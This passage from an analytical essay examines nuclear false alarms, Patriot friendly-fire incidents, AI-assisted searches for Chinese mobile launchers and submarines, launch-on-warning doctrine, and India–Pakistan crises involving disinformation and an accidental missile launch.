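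Miles argues there was no such scare. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, including the step from conventional to nuclear war, and described it as training. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. They lifted their own alert on 9 November, the day the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a hidden attack would have been most likely. At its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic business.

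Most accounts of the scare go back to Gordievsky, who remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow that nobody has since found. The board was more cautious than many of the books that cite it, and admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. Miles's evidence is also limited, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and some of his best witnesses were Soviet officers who spoke many years later and may not have wanted to admit to panic. But their accounts agree with documents written at the time, and the timing of the alert is hard to explain if Moscow expected an attack. Miles makes the stronger case about the leadership, although some local commanders may still have been worried.

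Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that the belief in a scare helped persuade President Reagan to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow.

### Two aircraft over Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since before it entered service, explains that a high risk of mistakes was acceptable for Safeguard because it would only have fired in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded, often with friendly aircraft.

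The Army at first told its units not to use the automatic mode. It allowed the mode during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to manage each shot by hand. Apparent success made commanders confident, and afterwards the Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

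Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them.

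The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because the power supply to its transponder had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. A second, simpler code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

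The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds, but only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew did so. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

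American officials blamed the Tornado's transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, most of which concerned how the US Army had set up, connected and staffed the battery.

Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had checked the track again. On 2 April, radar interference near Karbala produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor's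 seeker locked onto an American F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and the command post each mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and that each report made the other operators more confident. The command post then ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, operators at several stations believed in the same nonexistent missile. The public summary does not explain why they made this mistake. Clausewitz had warned of reports that confirm and colour one another. Here the reports came from the same type of equipment, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked.

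A panel of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare mistake was likely to kill somebody. The board faulted the electronic challenge system, which had also failed often in training exercises, and the weak links between radars. It also criticised operating Patriot largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack that Iraq never mounted, and recommended giving operators more control.

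Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training had not covered this. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but had never tested whether they could. When it tried out revised software in 2006, similar friendly-fire incidents occurred.

Grounds for doubt explain the difference between Petrov and the Patriot crews better than time does. Petrov had minutes, but by Miles's account he did not use them. He had a reason for doubt that came from outside the machine, and he had little faith in a new system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been taught to trust its system and could not see the wider air traffic that might have made it suspicious. Waiting was also less dangerous for Petrov. If he was wrong, the radars would soon show it, and his country might still be able to retaliate, whereas a Patriot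 crew that hesitated over a real anti-radiation missile could expect to die. Another minute would help such a crew only if it had other information to check.

### Do wars start by accident?

These errors did not start a war in either year. In 2003 the victims were allies, so their governments held inquiries instead of retaliating. The closest parallel between enemies was on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. According to Miles, Soviet officials were sure it was a spy plane, and Russian accounts describe the incident as the most dangerous of the decade. The Politburo met the next day, and in November it decided not to shoot down stray foreign aircraft in future.

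Some historians see this as the normal pattern. Marc Trachtenberg, an American historian of diplomacy, has argued that wars do not simply break out by accident, because leaders who sense that they are losing control of a crisis become more careful and pull back. CNAS gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington held off retaliating after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former American officials, apply the argument to Taiwan, saying that if Taiwan and the United States worry too much about accidents, they will look weak and make a deliberate Chinese attack more likely.

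The usual reply is that a record of near misses cannot show how close each one came to war. Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms or clashes between nuclear powers, each with the same chance of causing a war. If that chance was 10 per cent, the world had only about a one in eight chance of getting through all 20, so the clean record is fairly good evidence against a risk that high. If it was 2 per cent, the world had a two in three chance of getting through, so the record is of little use in telling that risk from no risk at all. These figures are invented, and real incidents are neither equally dangerous nor independent, but a 2 per cent risk each time would matter a great deal over a century.

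The same uncertainty is a reason for caution when compiling lists of near misses. If Miles is right, Able Archer does not belong on such a list, and a long list of frightening stories is no better a measure of risk than a short one. But the absence of a crisis does not show that the system was stable either. Torigian compares the triggering event to a match and the underlying conditions to kindling. Able Archer may have been a weak match, in which case it reveals little about how dry the kindling was. Torigian thinks the Petrov incident may reveal more, because the satellites did report an attack and the people who received the report were reluctant to believe it.

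Trachtenberg's argument is strongest where leaders know what has happened and have time to think, as they did in 1962. It is weaker when a warning leads them to believe they will lose their weapons if they wait, because pulling back then looks dangerous. It also doesn't cover soldiers who act before any leader knows, as the Patriot crews in Iraq did. A government would still have to turn their mistakes into a war, so the historians are right that an accident is seldom enough to start one on its own. That is a weak reason to tolerate accidents, though. Pottinger and Turpin worry that holding back forces looks weak, but this concern hardly applies to installing a second sensor or a working transponder.

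### From fixed rules to learned systems

None of these systems learned from data in the way current AI does. Patriot followed rules that its engineers had written, so after the Tornado was shot down, investigators could read the rules, find the one that was too broad and recommend a tighter one. A learned classifier is harder to correct, because there may be no single rule to change, and retraining it on descending Tornados could alter how it treats other aircraft. But a system that its makers understand can still be opaque to the soldiers who use it. Patriot's fault was as hidden from its crews as a learned classifier's would have been, because nobody had told them about the test results.

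The best AI models can weigh context, so they no longer fit Hawley's 2017 claim that computers could not handle ambiguous situations and had to leave them to people. They could easily produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, and a warning system built on one might have dismissed the false alarm from the clouds by itself. But it might also have produced an equally fluent argument that the five missiles were the first part of a larger attack. An officer would probably find that argument harder to dismiss than a siren. It was easier for Petrov to distrust Oko because it reported the number of missiles without giving any reasoning.

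Both failures also began in conditions that the designers had not allowed for. An alignment of sun and clouds triggered the Soviet alarm, and a descending friendly Tornado that sent no identification signal triggered the Patriot's. Machine-learning systems share this weakness. More varied training data would help them with cases like these, but it would not help a modern RYAN, which would have no past nuclear attacks to learn from. Such a system could track far more than 292 indicators, but it would still depend on reports from people whose superiors had told them to look for an attack.

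Much of what went wrong in Iraq could happen with a learned system too, because it had little to do with how the software worked. The Army taught crews to trust the system, let their other skills fade and cut them off from independent information. A more reliable system might even make the problem worse, since operators who almost never see an error get little practice in catching one. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite after 1983 to watch from a second angle. That remedy is easier to carry over to AI, provided the second source is independent. Two AI models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, as the two batteries near Karbala did.

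## The United States and China: AI in the search for hidden nuclear forces

China's nuclear deterrent depends on enough of its missiles surviving an American first strike to hit back. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 600 warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), while the United States has about 3,700. In November 2026 The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found that military researchers feared American AI would make China's missiles easier to find and destroy (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing thought AI could let the United States make a nuclear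 decision in 90 seconds or less, instead of 15 to 30 minutes.

Counterforce is strategists' term for an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. Posen worried in the 1980s that NATO would unintentionally begin such a campaign at sea. China hides more of its missiles on land, where AI has far more data to work with.

### How launchers and submarines hide

China cannot hide its missile silos. Researchers outside government found its new silo fields on commercial satellite images, so Beijing has to assume that Washington knows where they are. A mobile launcher, a heavy truck that carries a missile and raises it to fire, avoids being hit by moving. China keeps these trucks in fixed garrisons in peacetime. In a crisis it would probably send them to underground sites, and they would be exposed mainly while driving between sites.

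Submarines have much more room to hide. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, which makes even the first step of a search impractical. Chinese submarines are more vulnerable. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea at a time, and they are far noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine them to waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

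No single sensor finds a mobile launcher reliably. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see through cloud. Radar satellites can, but large vehicles are hard to tell apart in their images, and a radio receiver detects a convoy only when the convoy transmits. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might combine such sources quickly enough to track launchers almost in real time, with drones providing coverage between satellite passes.

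Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries that look somewhat like them. Software that reads satellite images recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but also mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers, so it flags 95 launchers and 1,000 lorries. A second program, which uses radio signals, has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the first program's. If analysts count only vehicles that both programs flag, they get a usable target list of about 90 launchers and 10 lorries, but they miss about ten launchers. If they count vehicles that either program flags, they miss hardly any launchers but have about 2,000 lorries to check. These figures are invented, but any search involves a trade-off between missing launchers and flagging lorries by mistake.

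At sea, the most useful method is passive sonar, which picks up a submarine's sound without emitting one that would reveal the listener. Software could separate the faint sound of an engine from the noise of waves and shipping. Navies could also lay sensors in advance across narrow passages that submarines have to use. The US Office of Naval Research has sponsored work on training AI to track submarines better than people can.

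### What searches have achieved so far

The best recent evidence on mobile launchers comes from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. That is much better than American pilots did against Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991, but most of Iran's launchers survived. CSIS credits years of intelligence work, infiltration of Iran's military, drones smuggled into the country and precision weapons, so it is hard to tell from this campaign what AI added.

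Horowitz, who has also worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, doubts that better tracking would be enough to disarm a country as large as China. An attacker would have to locate all the launchers at once, send their positions to missiles or aircraft, and hit them before they moved, while Chinese crews did everything they could to avoid it. Horowitz also concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But software that sorts intelligence for a conventional war could also sort it to help find launchers.

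Submarines look safer. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. The ocean may even be getting harder to search, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming was shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas it covered.

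Others expect faster change. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and Chinese claims that an AI-assisted system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say they know of no AI breakthrough that undermines American military superiority, but that another country would keep one secret. They also list underwater detection among the problems that suit AI research, because AI agents can try thousands of methods and checking each one takes few resources.

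That is a good reason not to rely on decades-long forecasts, although no algorithm can recover a sound that never reached a sensor. Sanchez's conclusion also applies to submarines that are hard to find now. It is less reassuring for China than for the United States, because China's submarines are noisy and most of its hidden missiles are on trucks.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

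| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 90% |

When *p* is 0.90, the attacker is almost certain to face retaliation. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the chance of a complete success from about one in three to nine in ten. High values of *p* are hard to reach because destroying each launcher takes several steps. If the attacker has to find it, track it, pass on its position and hit it in time, each step must succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time for *p* to reach 0.99.

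China cannot inspect the American software, which Washington has good reason to keep secret, so Beijing does not know which row of the table applies. A Chinese planner who assumes 0.999 when the true figure is 0.90 wastes money on extra launchers, while one who makes the opposite mistake may lose the whole deterrent. Planning for the worst figure is therefore sensible in peacetime, but it is dangerous in a crisis because it implies that any missiles not fired before an attack arrives will be lost.

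The attacker would also have trouble knowing the system's miss rate. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one launcher in 100, testers would need about 300 successes in a row, or about 3,000 for one in 1,000. The United States can practise following Chinese launchers in peacetime, but their crews are not yet trying to survive an attack, and nobody is jamming the sensors. Horowitz expects people to overestimate new technologies for a time, and overconfident users look less hard for errors. A good score on peacetime data could easily persuade a commander that the system belonged in the bottom row when it belonged in the middle one.

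The weakest assumption in the calculation is that errors are independent. If one AI model classifies every vehicle, a camouflage net that hides one launcher from it will probably hide others. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance that the model works perfectly and a 2 per cent chance that China has found a trick that saves half the launchers. The average is still one survivor, as in the middle row, but the chance that none survives rises from 37 per cent to 98, and there is a 2 per cent chance that about 50 survive. With independent errors, even six survivors would be very unlikely. Shared errors therefore make a disarming strike look more tempting, and make it much more disastrous when it fails. The trick might never appear in testing, since China would have good reason to save it for a war.

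CSIS used a more detailed model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate what would survive an American nuclear strike. It found that no more than two or three silo-based missiles would survive, even if China filled all its new silos. In the 2030s, a larger mobile force on high alert might keep at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still considers such a strike very difficult. It would use up too many of the warheads Washington needs to deter Russia, and American aircraft might not control the airspace where they would have to search. The United States would have to deal with China's submarines at the same time.

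Even in the bottom row of the table, a president who ordered the strike would run a one in ten risk of leaving at least one launcher able to fire. That gamble would be absurd in peacetime and becomes thinkable only if the president believes China is about to attack anyway. The American doctrine of damage limitation rests partly on this possibility. Talmadge (2019) describes it as a combination of forces to destroy or disable enemy nuclear weapons, missile defences to intercept the survivors, and civil defence. On this account, the aim is to make China worry that the United States can tolerate more risk in a crisis, and Washington need not intend to start a nuclear war. But if the doctrine worries Beijing, it also gives Beijing a reason to fire sooner.

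### When nuclear and conventional forces share a command post

An enemy can also stop missiles from firing by cutting them off from their commanders, and it may do so by mistake. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sites, sensors or communications, so an attack on one also hits the other. Acton (2018), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests that some nuclear and conventional command systems may be in the same places. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets.

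In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, Chinese conventional missiles are hitting American air bases in Japan. American software identifies a buried command post from its radio traffic and nearby vehicles, and labels it a conventional missile headquarters. The label is correct, but the post also passes orders to a nuclear brigade. The officers who approve the strike cannot see which signals led to the label, and the software does not warn them that some of the traffic involved nuclear forces. They destroy the post to protect the air bases.

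Suppose China's leaders lose contact with a nuclear missile brigade during a war with the United States. Its launchers may be safe in tunnels without a radio link, or the Americans may have destroyed them. Destruction will seem more likely to the leaders if they believe that American AI can find launchers. They could order other launchers to move, but moving launchers are easier to spot, and the Americans might mistake the movement for preparation to fire. They could let local commanders launch if they lose contact with Beijing, but this would make an unauthorised launch more likely. Or they could use a few nuclear weapons while they still have them, to force the Americans to stop attacking. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that China might see limited nuclear use as its least bad option if its nuclear forces were threatened, and that wartime conditions could make its leaders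 especially pessimistic about the threat.

Escalation could also start on the American side. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton describes two further ways attacks on shared systems could lead to nuclear use. If China attacked American warning satellites because they also helped to intercept its conventional missiles, Washington might misread this as preparation for a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Washington might also fear that, without those satellites, it would soon lose its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act before this "damage-limitation window" closed. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) also note the risk to satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

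Several scholars think the danger is much smaller. According to a review of Talmadge's article by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel were reassured by China's backup command links and its practice of keeping some forces apart. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* examined the pressure to use weapons before losing them, unauthorised or accidental launches, and attempts to limit damage, and judged the risk of a major conventional war inadvertently turning nuclear to be "extremely low". The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* adds that states have attacked systems that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war, and that entanglement may deter such attacks by making them too risky.

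Entanglement can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and nobody who approved the strike in the Taiwan example knew. Backup links give the optimists a stronger argument. If Beijing can reach the brigade by another route within minutes, it will learn that the launchers are safe, and most of the pressure to escalate will disappear. An American campaign that used AI to find and destroy the backups would restore that pressure. The optimists' case therefore depends heavily on which targets Washington chooses and on how much of its command network China expects to keep.

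### China's move towards launch on warning

China used to rely on absorbing a first strike before retaliating. Talmadge (2021) described its earlier nuclear force as small, vulnerable and kept at very low readiness in peacetime, which made its promise never to use nuclear weapons first easy to believe. China is now building the ability to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Pentagon calls this an "early warning counterstrike", which The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* likens to launch on warning.

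According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, quoted in Erickson (2025), China's warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile about a minute and a half after launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack. China has also probably put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on the same report, notes that in December 2024 China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a counterstrike launched on warning would require.

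Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that the sensors and the chain of command are better evidence of a change in doctrine than the number of warheads. The arithmetic supports this view. Two or three of China's silo missiles might survive an American strike if China waits, but it could have 100 in the air before the first silo is hit if it launches on warning. Launching on warning protects China even against an attacker who can find all its missiles, so AI cannot easily defeat it by improving the search.

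The downside is a greater danger from false alarms. A missile from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach China, so after the alert Chinese leaders would have perhaps 25 minutes to check the report, decide and send the order. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave them much less time. CSIS counted only three Chinese warning satellites in orbit. The Soviet Union's satellites were also new in 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered a false alarm. Petrov could dismiss the warning partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. A Chinese officer who believed that AI had made small, precise disarming strikes possible would have less reason to dismiss a warning of five missiles.

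Horowitz warns that fear of AI-driven warfare could push states towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to fire. But AI that detects a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. The risk falls if a government uses that time to check a second sensor, but it could also use it to launch earlier.

China denies that its policy has changed. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, quoted in China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), repeated China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and said that it kept its forces at the minimum its security required. Launch on warning is compatible with that promise if the warning is correct, but a false warning could lead China to use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

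### Geist's case that AI helps the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives as one reason that data may be wrong because of faulty sensors, incompetence or enemy deception. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which reports to discount, but that theory cannot come from the reports alone, because any data used to support it might also be wrong.

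The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation needs as the problem grows. Suppose radar shows 100 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion every second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra object would double the time. More sensors rule out some combinations, but they also add data that the computer has to reconcile with the rest. In the worst cases, the work grows faster than any government can add computers.

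Geist also expects the defender to respond. Missile designers responded to missile defences by adding multiple warheads and devices to confuse the interceptors, and air forces responded to radar by flying low and dropping strips of metal to clutter the screen. China knows its own launchers better than the Americans do and can test its tricks on them in private. AI could help it to design decoys, forge radio traffic and decide which launchers to move. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender's task is also easier because it needs to save only a few launchers, while the attacker needs to find nearly all of them. If 100 launchers hide among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to hit 1,000 targets, which would take far more warheads than Washington could spare.

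Lin points out that the book's result about complexity covers the worst case, and a commander may face only easier ones. Real software also looks for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing than trying every combination. This is a good reply for conventional war, where destroying 80 of 100 launchers would be a great success. It is weaker for a disarming strike, because an approximate answer that misses two launchers leaves two missiles to fire at American cities.

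A better objection is that an attacker might update its software in weeks, whereas armed forces change their nuclear weapons slowly. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Decoys and new driving routes take much less time, but China would still need to know that the old ones had stopped working. It can test its decoys against its own software but not against the American model, and a decoy that works against one may not work against the other, so even if China were safe, it might not be able to feel confident of that.

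Deception can also cause misreadings that lead to inadvertent escalation. If China fills the radio spectrum with signals from imaginary convoys to protect real ones, American analysts may conclude that it is preparing to launch. Geist is probably right that hiding will remain possible, which is good for crisis stability. Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. But forces that are harder to find are often harder to interpret too, so deception makes a crisis more confusing even though it reduces the temptation to attack.

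### Talmadge's case that politics comes before technology

The Geist debate assumes that finding the missiles would change what states do. Talmadge questions this in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). After examining three Cold War cases, she largely rejects the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. More often, she argues, governments and armed forces use technology to carry out plans they already have. On this view, the United States paid for sensors and weapons to find and threaten missiles because it already wanted to limit damage in a nuclear war, partly to strengthen its bargaining position in a crisis.

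Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's nuclear force have followed its leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union, and its present expansion follows a change of adversary. If that is right, better American software may affect which weapons China buys, but the political rivalry explains why it is buying them. Banning a particular AI tool would then achieve little if Washington still wanted to hold China's missiles at risk, because it would look for another way to do so.

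One answer is that a tool can matter even when it is not the original cause. In 1991 American leaders badly wanted to destroy Iraq's Scud launchers but largely failed because their pilots could not find them. A tool that found the launchers would have changed the campaign without changing anyone's aims. Three Cold War cases are also a small sample. Because AI is opaque, rivals may find it harder to judge than Cold War weapons, which they could often count or photograph.

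Johnson accepts much of Talmadge's point, arguing that technology affects war through what states believe about the balance of power. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees the nuclear relationship between China and the United States as increasingly shaped by widening gaps in perception, more than by deliberate design. An AI system rumoured to find every launcher could widen those gaps even if it missed half of them.

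Talmadge's own work on China shows that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. She warns that American attacks on China's missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems could lead to nuclear use, and all of those attacks would be choices of strategy. AI could make them faster and more thorough, and lead Beijing to expect worse. The United States could avoid targeting nuclear launchers and the command posts that conventional and nuclear forces share, much as Posen wanted NATO to avoid attacking Soviet missile submarines. But Washington would then have to accept more attacks from the conventional missiles that those posts control.

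## India and Pakistan: false information and crises set off by third parties

A third party can also start a crisis between two nuclear states. Cold War strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and stay out of it. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst that starts a chemical reaction and is left unchanged by it. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, bombs from Cairo fall on Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia because someone had to decide within minutes. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that retells the plot, suggests that this was too easy, since the story also needed false alarms, misunderstandings and two large countries already planning a war.

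### Forged reports and the 2016 false story

Many strategists considered catalytic war unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it has become more plausible because the outsider no longer needs a bomb. It only has to deceive people who have one. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Johnson sketches three ways to do this:

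- An armed group launches cyberattacks on two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. One of them concludes that a larger attack is coming and strikes first, and its rival sees unprovoked aggression.
- During a tense period, an outsider floods social media with fake satellite images and location data that show one state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. The other state cannot verify them, its generals press for action, and it attacks.
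- A state hires hackers to make a video of a rival's commanders planning a first strike, and leaks it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of that rival's enemy.

Johnson allows for other endings, in which software exposes the forgery or the accused state denies it convincingly through a private channel. The deception works only if the victim can't check it in time, which depends a good deal on what the forgery shows. A government can find out within minutes whether one of its own ports is on fire, but it needs much longer to find out whether the enemy's launchers have left their garrisons. Forgeries about an enemy's hidden preparations are therefore more dangerous.

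In December 2016 a false news story led Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, to issue a nuclear warning to Israel. AI was not involved. A website called AWD News had run a headline in which Israel's defence minister promised to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops into Syria. Asif believed the story even though it named Moshe Yaalon as the minister, who had resigned in May, according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel*, and its first paragraph contradicted the headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016). "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too," he wrote on Twitter on 23 December. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that the reports were entirely false, and Asif later deleted his message, according to NTI's *Fake News, Real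 Consequences*.

The correction took a day, which was soon enough because the two countries were not in a crisis and neither had forces ready to attack the other. No military orders are known to have followed. But the story fooled a member of a nuclear-armed government, so it isn't safe to assume that only the public believes false stories.

### The crisis of 2019

Crises between India and Pakistan usually begin with an older kind of third party, a militant group. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in the part of Kashmir that India administers. Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group based in Pakistan and formally banned there, claimed responsibility, and Pakistan denied any role. Whether this was a catalytic attack depends on how independent the group was of Pakistan's army, which the two governments dispute.

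On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India said was a Jaish training camp inside Pakistan. India called the strike "non-military" and claimed heavy casualties, which Pakistan denied. Pakistani aircraft hit back the next day. According to the timeline in *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (2020), a Pakistani official said Pakistan had deliberately aimed at open ground to show what it could do without inviting escalation. In the air battle that day Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, and India's air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters. The Indian air force did not admit that mistake until October.

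The most dangerous false belief of the crisis was that the other side was preparing to use nuclear weapons. According to *Hope Speech Detection* (2019), Pakistani media reported on 27 February that Prime Minister Imran Khan had chaired a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear warheads. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote in his memoir that his Indian counterpart told him that night that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief denied this and told Pompeo he believed India was preparing its own nuclear weapons. American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that it was wrong. Reuters reported that India had also threatened to fire at least six conventional missiles and that Pakistan had promised to answer with more.

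Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, which Khan called a gesture of peace, and the crisis wound down. If Pompeo's account is right, an outsider ended the confusion rather than causing it. But the account is his own recollection, and he had reason to exaggerate his role.

Johnson gives disinformation a bigger role in another essay for the Modern War Institute, where he writes that terrorists spread it on social media during a heated Indian election campaign and that the resulting anger led India to retaliate. This is hard to support, because the bombing was real and a group in Pakistan had claimed it. India had also retaliated in 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri, when no national election was approaching. False stories may have added to the anger, but nobody has shown that India would have held back without them.

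### The missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It flew about 124 kilometres into the country in under four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing no one. Outside analysts identified it as a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day and said the missile had been unarmed. India did not admit the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

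For two days, India gave no public explanation for the missile it had fired into Pakistan. Bloomberg, citing unnamed officials, reported that Pakistan had prepared to launch a similar missile in return but held back because something about the flight looked wrong. If the report is accurate, a retaliatory strike was closer than the calm public statements suggested.

Several things made restraint easy. India and Pakistan were not in a crisis, and a ceasefire had held for a year along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. A lone missile with no apparent target was as implausible an attack as the five missiles that Petrov's satellites reported in 1983. It was also too fast for Pakistan to respond before it landed, and afterwards Pakistan could see that it had no warhead and had harmed nobody. Pakistan lost nothing by waiting, since the crash had not made its own weapons any less safe.

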